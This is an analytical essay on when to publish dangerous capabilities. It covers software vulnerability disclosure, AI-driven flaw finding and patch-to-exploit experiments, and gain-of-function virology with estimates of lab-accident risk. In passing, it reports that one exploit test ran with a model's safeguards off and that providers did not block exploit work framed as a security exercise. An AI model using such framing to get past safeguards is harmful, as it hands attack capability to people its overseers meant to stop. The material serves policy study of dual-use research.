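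After disclosure, though, the number of attacks using these flaws grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Most of the secret attacks had hit only a few machines, presumably because a zero-day becomes less useful once victims notice it. Some attackers already knew about each of the 18 flaws, but publication gave them to many more. This is evidence against a common form of the defensive argument, that publishing does no harm when attackers already know. But attackers often use secret flaws against valuable targets, so the harm grew less than the number of attacks did. Without disclosure, attackers would also have kept using the flaws against victims who could not defend themselves.

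### Publishing a flaw and publishing a working tool

If Shevlane and Dafoe are right that ready-made exploit code helps even unskilled attackers, publishing an exploit should increase attacks more than publishing a description of the vulnerability. Rescorla reports that Browne and colleagues, who studied very few vulnerabilities, found that break-ins stay fairly rare while only a description is available and increase dramatically once a tool appears. Arora and colleagues detected no effect of public exploit code on attacks against their honeypots, but that result depends on a single vulnerability, so it means little.

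*Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2019), by Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, offers a larger comparison, covering about 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018. Some 9,700 of them had public exploit code. Attackers had used about 4,200 of the 76,000, and roughly half of those had public code. Attackers therefore used about 22 percent of the vulnerabilities with public code and 3 percent of those without.

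Public code did not necessarily cause this sevenfold difference. Serious flaws in popular products attract both researchers and attackers, and some of the code appeared only after attacks had begun. Attackers also often manage without public code, as they did with the other half of the exploited flaws. The comparison is consistent with public code having a moderate effect, mostly on less skilled attackers.

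Defenders also use exploits. An administrator can run one to confirm that a patch works, and a security company can use one to write a detection rule. Often a safer substitute is enough. A scanner can check whether a machine has the flaw without taking control of it, and a vendor can give security companies the details privately. Under the decision rule, the need for *public* exploit code is then low, even if defenders badly need information about the flaw. The need for public code is higher when a vendor denies that a flaw is serious and only a demonstration will convince its customers.

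The dispute extends to tools that do not depend on any particular flaw. These *offensive security tools*, such as Cobalt Strike and Sliver, can hide code in a computer's memory, steal passwords or move from one machine to the next. Security professionals use them in tests and publish many of them for free. In 2020, Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, searched malware samples and public reports for traces of 129 open-source tools and identified the groups that had adopted each one. The users ranged from minor criminals to state-backed spies, and the most popular tools were code for hiding in memory and programs for controlling a computer remotely.

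Litvak's map shows that attackers benefit from shared tools, but it cannot establish what they would have done without them, though some of his details offer evidence. Attackers made less use of open-source password stealers, apparently because underground forums offered better ones. Publishing another password stealer would therefore have added little risk, whereas publishing a convenient new way to hide in memory might have saved many groups substantial work. Attackers also rarely adopted tools that took deep understanding to use.

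Supporters of publication reply that shared tools are easier to detect. If a hundred groups use the same program, one good detection rule can catch them all, while a group that writes its own tools is harder to recognize. People who cannot afford commercial tools, including the staff of small organizations, can also train with public ones. Both points are reasonable, but the first holds only for organizations that have up-to-date detection software and someone to read its warnings. Skilled attackers also alter the code to avoid detection, so shared tools may save them time without making them easier to find.

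No study seems to have compared attacks or detection rates before and after the release of many such tools, so neither side can prove its case. As a compromise, Litvak suggested that authors build distinctive values into their tools so that unmodified copies are easy to spot. Publishing detection rules with the tool would serve the same purpose. These measures preserve most of the tools' value for training and take the author little effort, but they mainly stop attackers who do not bother to change the code.

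### Which kinds of publication the evidence supports

Reporting a flaw privately, with a credible deadline for publishing it, is the best-supported approach. Publicity pushes vendors to fix flaws, but early details help attackers exploit them. A deadline can put pressure on vendors while limiting attackers' early access to details. The case for immediate full disclosure is much weaker, except when attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor refuses to act. In those cases, users need to know about the flaw to protect themselves, and the vendor would make little use of more time.

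Once a patch is available, publishing a description of the flaw is usually right. Users need a reason to install the patch, and attackers can learn much about the flaw from the patch anyway. The evidence for withholding a working exploit for some weeks after that is weaker, but defenders usually lose little by waiting. For general attack tools, the decision to publish should depend on what attackers can already get and whether the author also supplies a way to detect the tool.

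Nearly all of this evidence predates AI models that can find and exploit flaws, and its timing figures are the least likely to still hold. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (2026) reports that security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to build an exploit from a published patch in half an hour. In the 2003 honeypot data, the first attack on a newly patched flaw came after 16 days. Withholding exploit code now delays only attackers who lack such a model or don't know how to use it.

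Rescorla's case for silence has also become weaker, because a finder who keeps quiet can no longer assume that nobody else knows about the flaw. When Anand reported a flaw in an online store in April 2026, he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. One case does not establish a rate, but if p, the chance that someone else finds the flaw, rises to 0.95, reporting it reduces total harm whenever secret attacks would do more than about 5 percent as much harm as public ones.

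The vendor's incentive has not changed, since customers still bear most of the cost of a late patch. Anand wants deadlines shorter than 90 days, which makes sense if others will soon find the same flaw. The model of Arora, Telang and Xu implies that this works only if vendors can also patch faster. In the earlier example, if AI cut the cost of writing a patch to a quarter, the shortest deadline the vendor would meet would fall from 25 days to 12.5. If AI sped up only the search for flaws, a two-week deadline would leave users exposed to public attacks for 11 days before the patch arrived.

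## Whether flaws found with AI are fixed before they are exploited

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but finding a flaw protects no one until people fix it and install the fix. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and run a fake bank site that looked genuine. Someone had to check that the flaw was real and report it to wolfSSL's maintainers, who had to write and release a patch. Device makers then have to include the new version in their own updates, and owners have to install those updates.

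The best public record of how many flaws pass each step comes from Project Glasswing. Through this project, Anthropic has given selected organizations access to its strongest hacking models since April 2026. Anthropic also uses the models itself to search open-source software for flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source search, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products quietly.

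### From discovery to patch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and judged 1,587 to be real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

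Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days before a flaw is made public. Some fix flaws without announcing it, so the count probably missed some patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Later figures help test the first reason. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals for flaws of every severity to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published new totals in November.

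| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, so more time helped. But maintainers received about 21 reports a day over this period and patched about three flaws a day, and the number of reports without a known patch tripled to 4,458. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May 22, 967 of those early reports would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some of them may not need one, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the first 1,596 reports unchecked. Still, the 90-day window explains only part of the low number of patches, and the overload on maintainers seems to explain much of the rest.

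Most candidates have not reached a maintainer. By November, the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own project and check the results themselves.

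This gives the checking to the people who know the code best, but they often have little time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl had judged that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Curl is only one project, but each wrong report took time that someone there could have spent on a patch.

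### The dispute over the numbers

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has become the main critic of these results. In September its researcher Patrick Garrity compared Anthropic's dashboard of totals with its ledger, a public list of individual findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, and that the dashboard counted 421 patches while the ledger marked just 202 findings as fixed. By November the ledger showed 217 fixes, and VulnCheck concluded that only 15 more flaws had been fixed in two months.

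The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period. The ledger names the project and the type of flaw only after the disclosure window closes, so it probably lists fewer fixes than have been made. VulnCheck's own research found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, more than twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. A flaw's finder usually waits for a patch before publishing, so this also suggests that the ledger undercounts fixes. The dashboard is therefore the better guide to how many patches exist, although its total of 629 is still a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

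Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Anthropic's May figures also suggest that Claude exaggerates, because reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for just 62 percent of the flaws that Claude had rated that way. Maintainers may sometimes play down flaws in their own work, but outside reviewers have less reason to. Anyone who relies on Claude's ratings will greatly overestimate the harm that defenders could prevent.

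VulnCheck also asked how Anthropic could claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings were valid when the ledger contained so many duplicates. By Anthropic's definition, a finding is valid if the bug exists, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. The percentage therefore shows that few of the reviewed findings described nonexistent bugs, but it doesn't measure how many were useful.

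The number of duplicates in the ledger rose in eight weeks from 2 to 1,670, which is nearly a quarter of all entries. Some may be cases where Claude found the same bug twice. If most are bugs that other people had reported, rediscovery is now far more common than in the 2017 studies. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is clearer evidence that others are finding the same flaws.

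Anthropic and VulnCheck both have a commercial interest here. Anthropic can promote its models by citing large numbers of flaws found. VulnCheck helps customers decide which vulnerabilities deserve attention, and that service is worth more if most of them don't. Both agree that AI is good at finding flaws and that human checking limits how many flaws are reported to maintainers.

### Organizations that fix their own code

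Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating on how the program crashes, without testing whether an attack would work. Most attackers would have to combine several bugs, even high-severity ones, to take over a computer.

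Companies that scan their own software have also moved quickly. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Like Mozilla's numbers, this figure doesn't show what share of the flaws found were fixed. But it is more than three times the number of patches that open-source maintainers had produced from Anthropic's reports by November.

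Anthropic says the main reason is that these companies are repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who hear of a flaw through coordinated disclosure. According to Mozilla, its system tests each suspected bug by running the code and dismisses those it cannot reproduce. Mozilla also compares new findings with known bugs and passes them to engineers who know the affected part of the browser. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla also decides when to release a new version, which Firefox downloads automatically.

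A volunteer often has none of this help and cannot control how many reports arrive. A company also has a stronger incentive to fix flaws, because it suffers directly if someone breaks into its systems. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organizations, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a further $35 million in Claude credits. Credits can pay for AI to check reports and draft patches, but they do not directly pay a maintainer to review them. Maintainers still need to do that review because AI-written patches can introduce new security risks, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes.

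Under the decision rule, the difference in conversion greatly changes how long a restriction must delay attackers to break even. Suppose a restriction takes away 90 percent of defenders' access, and need and the other invented numbers from the first example stay the same. The restriction breaks even with a delay of 16 days if 12 percent of the work ends as protection, but needs nearly four months if 90 percent does. The 12 percent figure is the patched share of Anthropic's reports. It could be too low, because it misses patches that are silent or still to come, or too high, because it counts patches that users have not installed.

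Not all of these successes show that the restricted model was needed. The 2,100 patches came from Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available. In an earlier project with Mozilla, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mythos Preview then found more than ten times as many, which suggests that it was much better at finding them, though Mozilla had also improved its methods by then.

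Much less is known about the other partners. In October Anthropic said that these partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, based on a survey of only some of them. This figure does not show how many they fixed. Published figures suggest that many fixes were released. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organizations published in June, more than three times the highest monthly number before Mythos Preview was announced. Publishing each vulnerability also revealed to attackers a flaw that some users had not yet patched.

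### How quickly attackers can use a patch

So far, attackers appear to have exploited few of the flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck knew of attacks on 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, or 0.45 percent. In the study of 76,000 older vulnerabilities described earlier, the share was about 5.5 percent, but attackers had had years to exploit many of those. VulnCheck takes the low figure as a sign that the flaws are not very useful to attackers, but it could also mean that the patches came in time. The figure excludes the thousands of reported flaws that are still secret and unpatched.

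Two experiments measured how quickly AI can use a security fix to develop an attack. In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic gave several Claude models recent security patches for Firefox and Windows (*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). In October, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on six Firefox releases, using only information that was public when each came out.

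| | Firefox, June | Windows, June | Firefox, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
| Sample | 18 patches | 21 patches | 6 releases |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 | One for each release |
| Time | First in under an hour, all in about 12 hours | At most 5.7 hours each | 12 to 48 hours |
| Computing cost per exploit | Not stated | About $2,000 | About $1,000 |
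| Target | One browser component | Complete system | Complete browser |

The June tests were easier than real attacks in some ways. The Firefox component ran outside the browser, without the browser's other protections. The Windows flaws were useful only to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. Generally available models also did much worse than Mythos Preview. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced two Firefox exploits and none for Windows.

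Epoch AI's test was closer to a real attack. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had to pick out the security fixes among Mozilla's public code changes, where Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements. The test produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. None of the companies that provided the model blocked the work, though the researchers presented it as a security exercise.

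But $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after the preparation is done. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, and a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser without success. Their attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27. The results show that an open-weight model can sometimes do this work by itself, but not that every published fix can now easily be turned into an attack.

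There is some evidence of similar speed outside the laboratory. A researcher at the security company Dream told Axios that an attacker had built a working exploit nine hours after the disclosure of a critical flaw and aimed it at government customers (*AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026). Besides writing an exploit, however, attackers have to find vulnerable targets, reach them and avoid detection.

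### Why a few days now matter

The *patch gap* is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on users' machines. For the Firefox patches in the June study, the median time from publication in Mozilla's code to release was 19 days. On Windows, Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organization's machines, and it does not force a restart until day 11.

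Such delays were often safe when exploits took a long time to write. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took attackers a month or more to exploit. The number of days users are exposed to a working exploit is the patch gap minus the time an attacker needs to write it.

| Patch gap | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes 2 days | Exploit takes 12 hours |
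|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 | 58 | 59.5 |
| 19 days | 0 | 17 | 18.5 |
| 7 days | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 2 days | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Now that attackers can develop an exploit in two days, shortening a 19-day gap to a week removes about two thirds of the exposure to this kind of attack. It made no difference when exploits took a month. Further improvements in AI matter less than the length of the gap, since cutting development time to 12 hours adds only a day and a half of exposure.

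Mozilla now releases its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Chrome also ships weekly. That helps, but GLM-5.3 succeeded against six Firefox versions that came out about a week apart. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and to move them from test versions to users faster. However, less testing makes faulty updates more likely, and a fix is no longer private once it ships. The Windows result shows that the best models can work out what a patch changed even without the source code.

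### Organizations that patch late

Releasing security updates faster does little for organizations that don't install them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls these "trailing-edge organizations" and cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Some of the rest may install updates promptly without such a policy. The survey also found that only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

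Carelessness is only one reason organizations are slow to patch. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that IT teams often have to test a patch to make sure it won't crash their systems, and that many patches require downtime. Factories and hospitals may have equipment they can update only during fixed maintenance periods. When vendors publish three times as many serious flaws in a month, these teams also have far more patches to test.

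An organization that takes 90 days to install patches was already exposed for 60 days when exploits took 30 days to write, so faster exploit writing does not change much for it. An increase in the number of people who can attack it matters more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that many poorly defended firms have escaped attack so far because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. If AI makes each attack take little effort, smaller victims become worth attacking.

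Rescorla's objection to finding flaws applies most to organizations that patch late, since a patch reveals the flaw to attackers long before these organizations install it. But they can reduce the danger in ways that don't depend on any particular patch. Anthropic recommends two-factor authentication, safer default settings and detailed logs, none of which requires access to a powerful hacking model.

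### The long run

Many people who worry about this period still expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that attackers have had the advantage because the code they can attack is finite but too large to defend completely with earlier tools. If AI lets defenders search all of it, the number of old flaws should fall, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Developers can also scan new code before releasing it, as Mozilla plans to do.

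Firefox offers some support for this. The bugs Mozilla made public include two, 15 and 20 years old, that years of testing had missed. Removing such bugs is a lasting gain if the repairs do not create others. Mozilla also saw Mythos Preview repeatedly try one way of escaping the browser's protections and fail, because engineers had earlier redesigned that part of Firefox. Such a redesign can block many attacks without anyone finding each flaw. Xiao and colleagues similarly recommend rewriting critical software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

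But nobody has yet shown that undiscovered flaws are running out. Mozilla says it has not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Its experience with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview suggests that a stronger model can find many flaws in code that a weaker one has already searched. A fall in discoveries may therefore only mean that the current model has reached its limit. Programmers also keep adding code, including AI-written code that has flaws. The growing number of reported but unpatched flaws in open-source software is a bad sign for projects with fewer staff than Mozilla.

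The transition may also last longer than any head start. Experts who spoke to Axios in July expected attackers to benefit from automation two to three years before defenders do. According to Fasano and colleagues, Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about five months. By early September, shortly after the release of GLM-5.3, Anthropic knew of only 421 patches for the flaws it had found in open-source software. Mozilla had shipped hundreds of fixes to Firefox users by then, so how much defenders gained from those five months depended heavily on who was responsible for the code.

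## Gain-of-function research and whether defenders need the dangerous capability

Some virology experiments create a danger that did not exist before, in the hope of learning how to defend against something similar. Finding a flaw in Firefox does not, because the flaw exists whether or not anyone looks for it. The case for these experiments depends heavily on need, which is low if a safer method would do. It also depends on how well the results can be converted into protection, because a laboratory result takes far longer than a software patch to protect anyone.

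### From the ferret experiments to the 2026 ban

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two virologists, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, each led a team that produced a version able to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they wanted to identify genetic markers of this ability so that health agencies could watch for them in wild viruses.

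In March 2012, the US advisory board that had wanted to cut key details from both papers voted unanimously to publish a revised version of one and 12 to 6 to publish the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had already agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

In 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services set seven conditions for funding this kind of research on H5N1. One was that no feasible, less risky method could answer the same scientific question. Another was that the virus could arise naturally, which Epstein considers the most important condition because a virus that couldn't would threaten people only if a laboratory released it. For such a virus, V in the decision rule, the harm that defenders could prevent, is close to zero.

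In 2014 federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax samples that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of these lapses involved an enhanced virus, but that October the U.S. government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause in December 2017 with a framework that required officials outside the funding agency to review each proposal and consider whether a safer method existed.

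Only four proposals went through this review in seven years. Reviewers approved two with changes, allowed only the less dangerous parts of the third and rejected the fourth. But in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of this kind. Either many of them misunderstood the definition, or most of the research escaped review. Reviewers rarely had to decide whether defenders needed the dangerous version of an experiment, so we can learn little from their decisions about how often defenders did.

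In May 2025, an executive order replaced review of this research with a halt. Within days, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, stopped accepting proposals for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to its *Implementation Update*. It later suspended existing projects. The policy of July 20, 2026 bars federal money for the seven outcomes described earlier. It is the first explicit federal prohibition, according to NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

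The independent board that rules on borderline research should normally decide within 90 days, or within 30 if the work is critical to national security or responds to a declared emergency. Purely computational research remains legal to fund unless it involves countries or institutions of concern. Agencies had until mid-November to explain how they would apply the policy, but in late November Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes still showed NIH's rules as pending and the suspended projects as paused. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

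The new policy has no condition about safer methods. Applicants for borderline work must show that it is not dangerous, but not that it is needed. Need still affects how the board decides these cases, because the US government asks reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm it could cause.

### Two versions of the alternatives test

Under the 2013 and 2017 rules, reviewers considered whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. A researcher can usually pass that test by asking a narrow question. For example, almost the only way to find out whether a particular virus can become transmissible between mammals is to try to make it so.

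Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, proposed a broader test, based on whether safer methods could bring the same public health benefit. They drew it from the Nuremberg Code, which allows risky experiments on people only if no other method would yield the same good for society. The code protects participants, but Lipsitch and his co-authors argue that its principles should also cover bystanders whom an escaped virus could infect, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, likewise objected that the official test ignores how different experiments can serve the same values.

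The broader test fits the decision rule better because the rule measures protection, not knowledge. It also accounts for how else the money could be spent. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that the real choice is between two ways of spending the same budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant would buy 5 units of protection if spent on enhancing a virus and 4 if spent on safer research. A ban on enhancement then reduces protection by only 1 unit, so need is 1/5, or 0.2. If the safer research would buy 6 units, defenders gain from the ban.

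This reasoning assumes that the money moves to the best alternative, which a government may not allow. In October 2026, NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said that this conflicted with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Collecting wild viruses carries a risk of infection, but it does not create a new strain. When a government bans a safer method like this one, defenders have more need of the dangerous one.

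Fouchier and Kawaoka belonged to Scientists for Science, a group that defended the research in 2014. The group stated that such work "can be performed safely and is essential", and that any comparison of its risks and benefits is unreliable because its results are often unexpected. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the experiments funded in its place could also lead to unexpected benefits. Their reply seems right. The chance of unexpected benefits is a good reason to fund science in general, but it doesn't favor the most dangerous experiments unless someone can explain why they would produce more of those benefits.

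### Choosing vaccine strains

Supporters say that if scientists create a likely pandemic strain in advance, manufacturers can prepare and stockpile a matching vaccine. The decision is which strain the stockpiled vaccine should target.

The ferret experiments do not seem to have changed that decision. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccines made without the experiments' results, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no effect on preparations afterwards. Both were prominent critics of such research and were writing only two years after publication, so they might have missed a slower effect. But a supporter should be able to name a vaccine that the results improved.

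Lipsitch and Galvani also doubted that the method could work. An experiment explores only a few of the genetic routes by which a virus might become transmissible, and what spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. Nobody can know whether a vaccine against the laboratory strain would work against the next pandemic strain. Vaccine developers had pointed out that they made many, if not all, existing vaccines without understanding in detail how the virus spreads.

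Instead of gain-of-function research, Lipsitch and Galvani proposed faster vaccine production and universal flu vaccines, which target parts of the virus that vary little between strains. Universal vaccines were still in trials in 2014, so they were at most a better investment, not yet a replacement. But a vaccine based on a guess about the next strain wasn't a reliable defense either.

The argument is much stronger for modifying vaccine viruses to grow well. Making these high-growth strains can technically count as gain of function, but the 2017 White House guidance exempted this work, along with routine surveillance. Need is high because manufacturers depend on the modified strains for production, and conversion is high because the strains go directly into making vaccines.

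### Reading surveillance data

The ferret experiments were mainly supposed to help with surveillance. Health agencies would compare viruses from birds with a list of dangerous mutations and act early when they found a match, perhaps by culling flocks, closing markets or ordering a vaccine. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes how 22 virologists made much the same case in 2013 for similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu.

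A list of mutations is useful only if a mutation has roughly the same effect in different viruses. But a mutation's effect often depends on the rest of the virus's genes, a phenomenon called *epistasis*. When researchers put the mutations from the ferret experiments into more recent H5N1 strains, those strains did not bind well to human cells. Another mutation, already known as a danger sign before the ferret experiments, caused concern when it appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic strain, but it did not make that strain more severe or more transmissible.

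Even a reliable list would have been hard to use. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly dangerous bird flu, almost all H5N1, involving over 5 million birds. In that time, the main US database received about 1,400 full or partial H5N1 sequences from birds, or roughly one for every 3,600 birds in the outbreaks. Most were more than eight months old when they became public. Sequencing has become much cheaper since then, so the delay is probably shorter now, but the sequenced viruses are still a small share of those circulating in wild birds.

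A warning also helps only if agencies act on it. H7N9 was already infecting people in 2013, and virus samples from patients could spread through the air between ferrets without any enhancement. That was a stronger warning than a match with a list of mutations, yet most live bird markets in China stayed open.

Supporters can reply that analysts use these mutations when they assess new viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this, but found no evidence that it improved predictions, since nobody had identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began. Nobody has shown that the mutations are useless either, and they might become more valuable as scientists learn to predict how mutations interact.

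The strongest argument for the experiments is that they proved H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals through a small number of mutations. Lipsitch and Inglesby conceded that no safer experiment could have proved this, so need is 1 for this result. But responsible governments were already planning for an H5N1 pandemic, and experts still disagreed afterwards about whether the virus could spread efficiently between people. A dangerous capability can therefore be the only way to learn something that protects hardly anyone.

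### Developing drugs

Supporters of the ferret experiments mostly cited surveillance and vaccines, so the argument that gain-of-function research helps drug development depends on other experiments. A company developing an antiviral wants to know how easily the virus could become resistant to it, because the answer can affect decisions such as whether to abandon the drug or combine it with another. But resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy, so this research may fall under the ban if it could also cause serious harm to society.

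Lipsitch and Galvani list several safer methods, including computer models of how a drug binds to a viral protein, tests on single proteins and experiments with viruses that cannot reproduce. Researchers can also use natural viruses to find targets for drugs that act on the patient's own cells.

Epistasis limits these substitutes as well as the lists of mutations. One mutation that causes drug resistance crippled some strains of H1N1 flu but made others fitter, even without the drug. A test on an isolated protein could miss such an effect, and Lipsitch and Galvani accept that a full understanding of transmission will eventually require studies of whole viruses. But many of these questions can be studied in seasonal flu strains, to which people already have some immunity, rather than in potential pandemic viruses. Drug development therefore probably needs risky research more than surveillance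 does, but much of that need is for moderately risky experiments, not the most dangerous ones.

### The chance of an accident

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the danger by multiplying the yearly chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected, the chance that the infection spreads widely, and the number of people a pandemic would kill.

For the first number, they used US records of work with especially dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. The records showed 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. For the second, they cited a simulation in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013), which put the chance of uncontrolled spread at about 10 to 20 percent. They also cited simpler models that gave 5 to 60 percent. They assumed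 that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of 7 billion people and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. The highest death rate is that of people who caught H5N1 from birds.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that it spreads widely | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
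| Expected deaths, per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

Their published range is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths, because they rounded and used a slightly lower maximum death toll. They also gave 2 million as the lowest death toll of a pandemic, which must be a mistake, since their inputs give 17 million. A second set of records, from NIH laboratories, showed 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one infection per 100 full-time workers each year. This rate gave a range of 10,000 to over 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

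The high estimate is more than a thousand times the low one, mostly because nobody knows how deadly the virus would be. Lipsitch and Inglesby warned that even the low figure might be too high. Most of this work takes place in laboratories with more protection than level 3 requires, and vaccines and antiviral drugs can protect the staff. The virus might also kill fewer than 1 percent of those infected, or not spread between people at all. But the estimates could also understate the harm, because countries with weaker safety standards might take up the research and the calculation counts only deaths.

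The yearly risk grows with the number of laboratories. Lipsitch and Galvani considered ten laboratories working for ten years. If each laboratory has a 0.2 percent chance of an infection each year, the chance of at least one infection over the decade is 1 − 0.998^100, or 18 percent. If a tenth of infections spread widely, the program has about a 2 percent chance of starting a pandemic.

Fouchier started from the same data but took account of his own laboratory's precautions. He estimated that such work would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years, as *Gain-of-Function Research* reports. That is a yearly chance of about 3 in 100 billion, more than 3 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure. At that rate, even a virus that killed 1.6 billion people would cause about 0.05 expected deaths a year.

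The gap comes almost entirely from different estimates of how much the precautions reduce the risk. Six or seven independent safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold would be enough to explain it. But safeguards can fail together. When a federal laboratory contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1 in 2014, anyone who trusted the label would have had no reason to take the precautions meant for H5N1. A worker who does not notice or report an accident may miss both antiviral treatment and quarantine.

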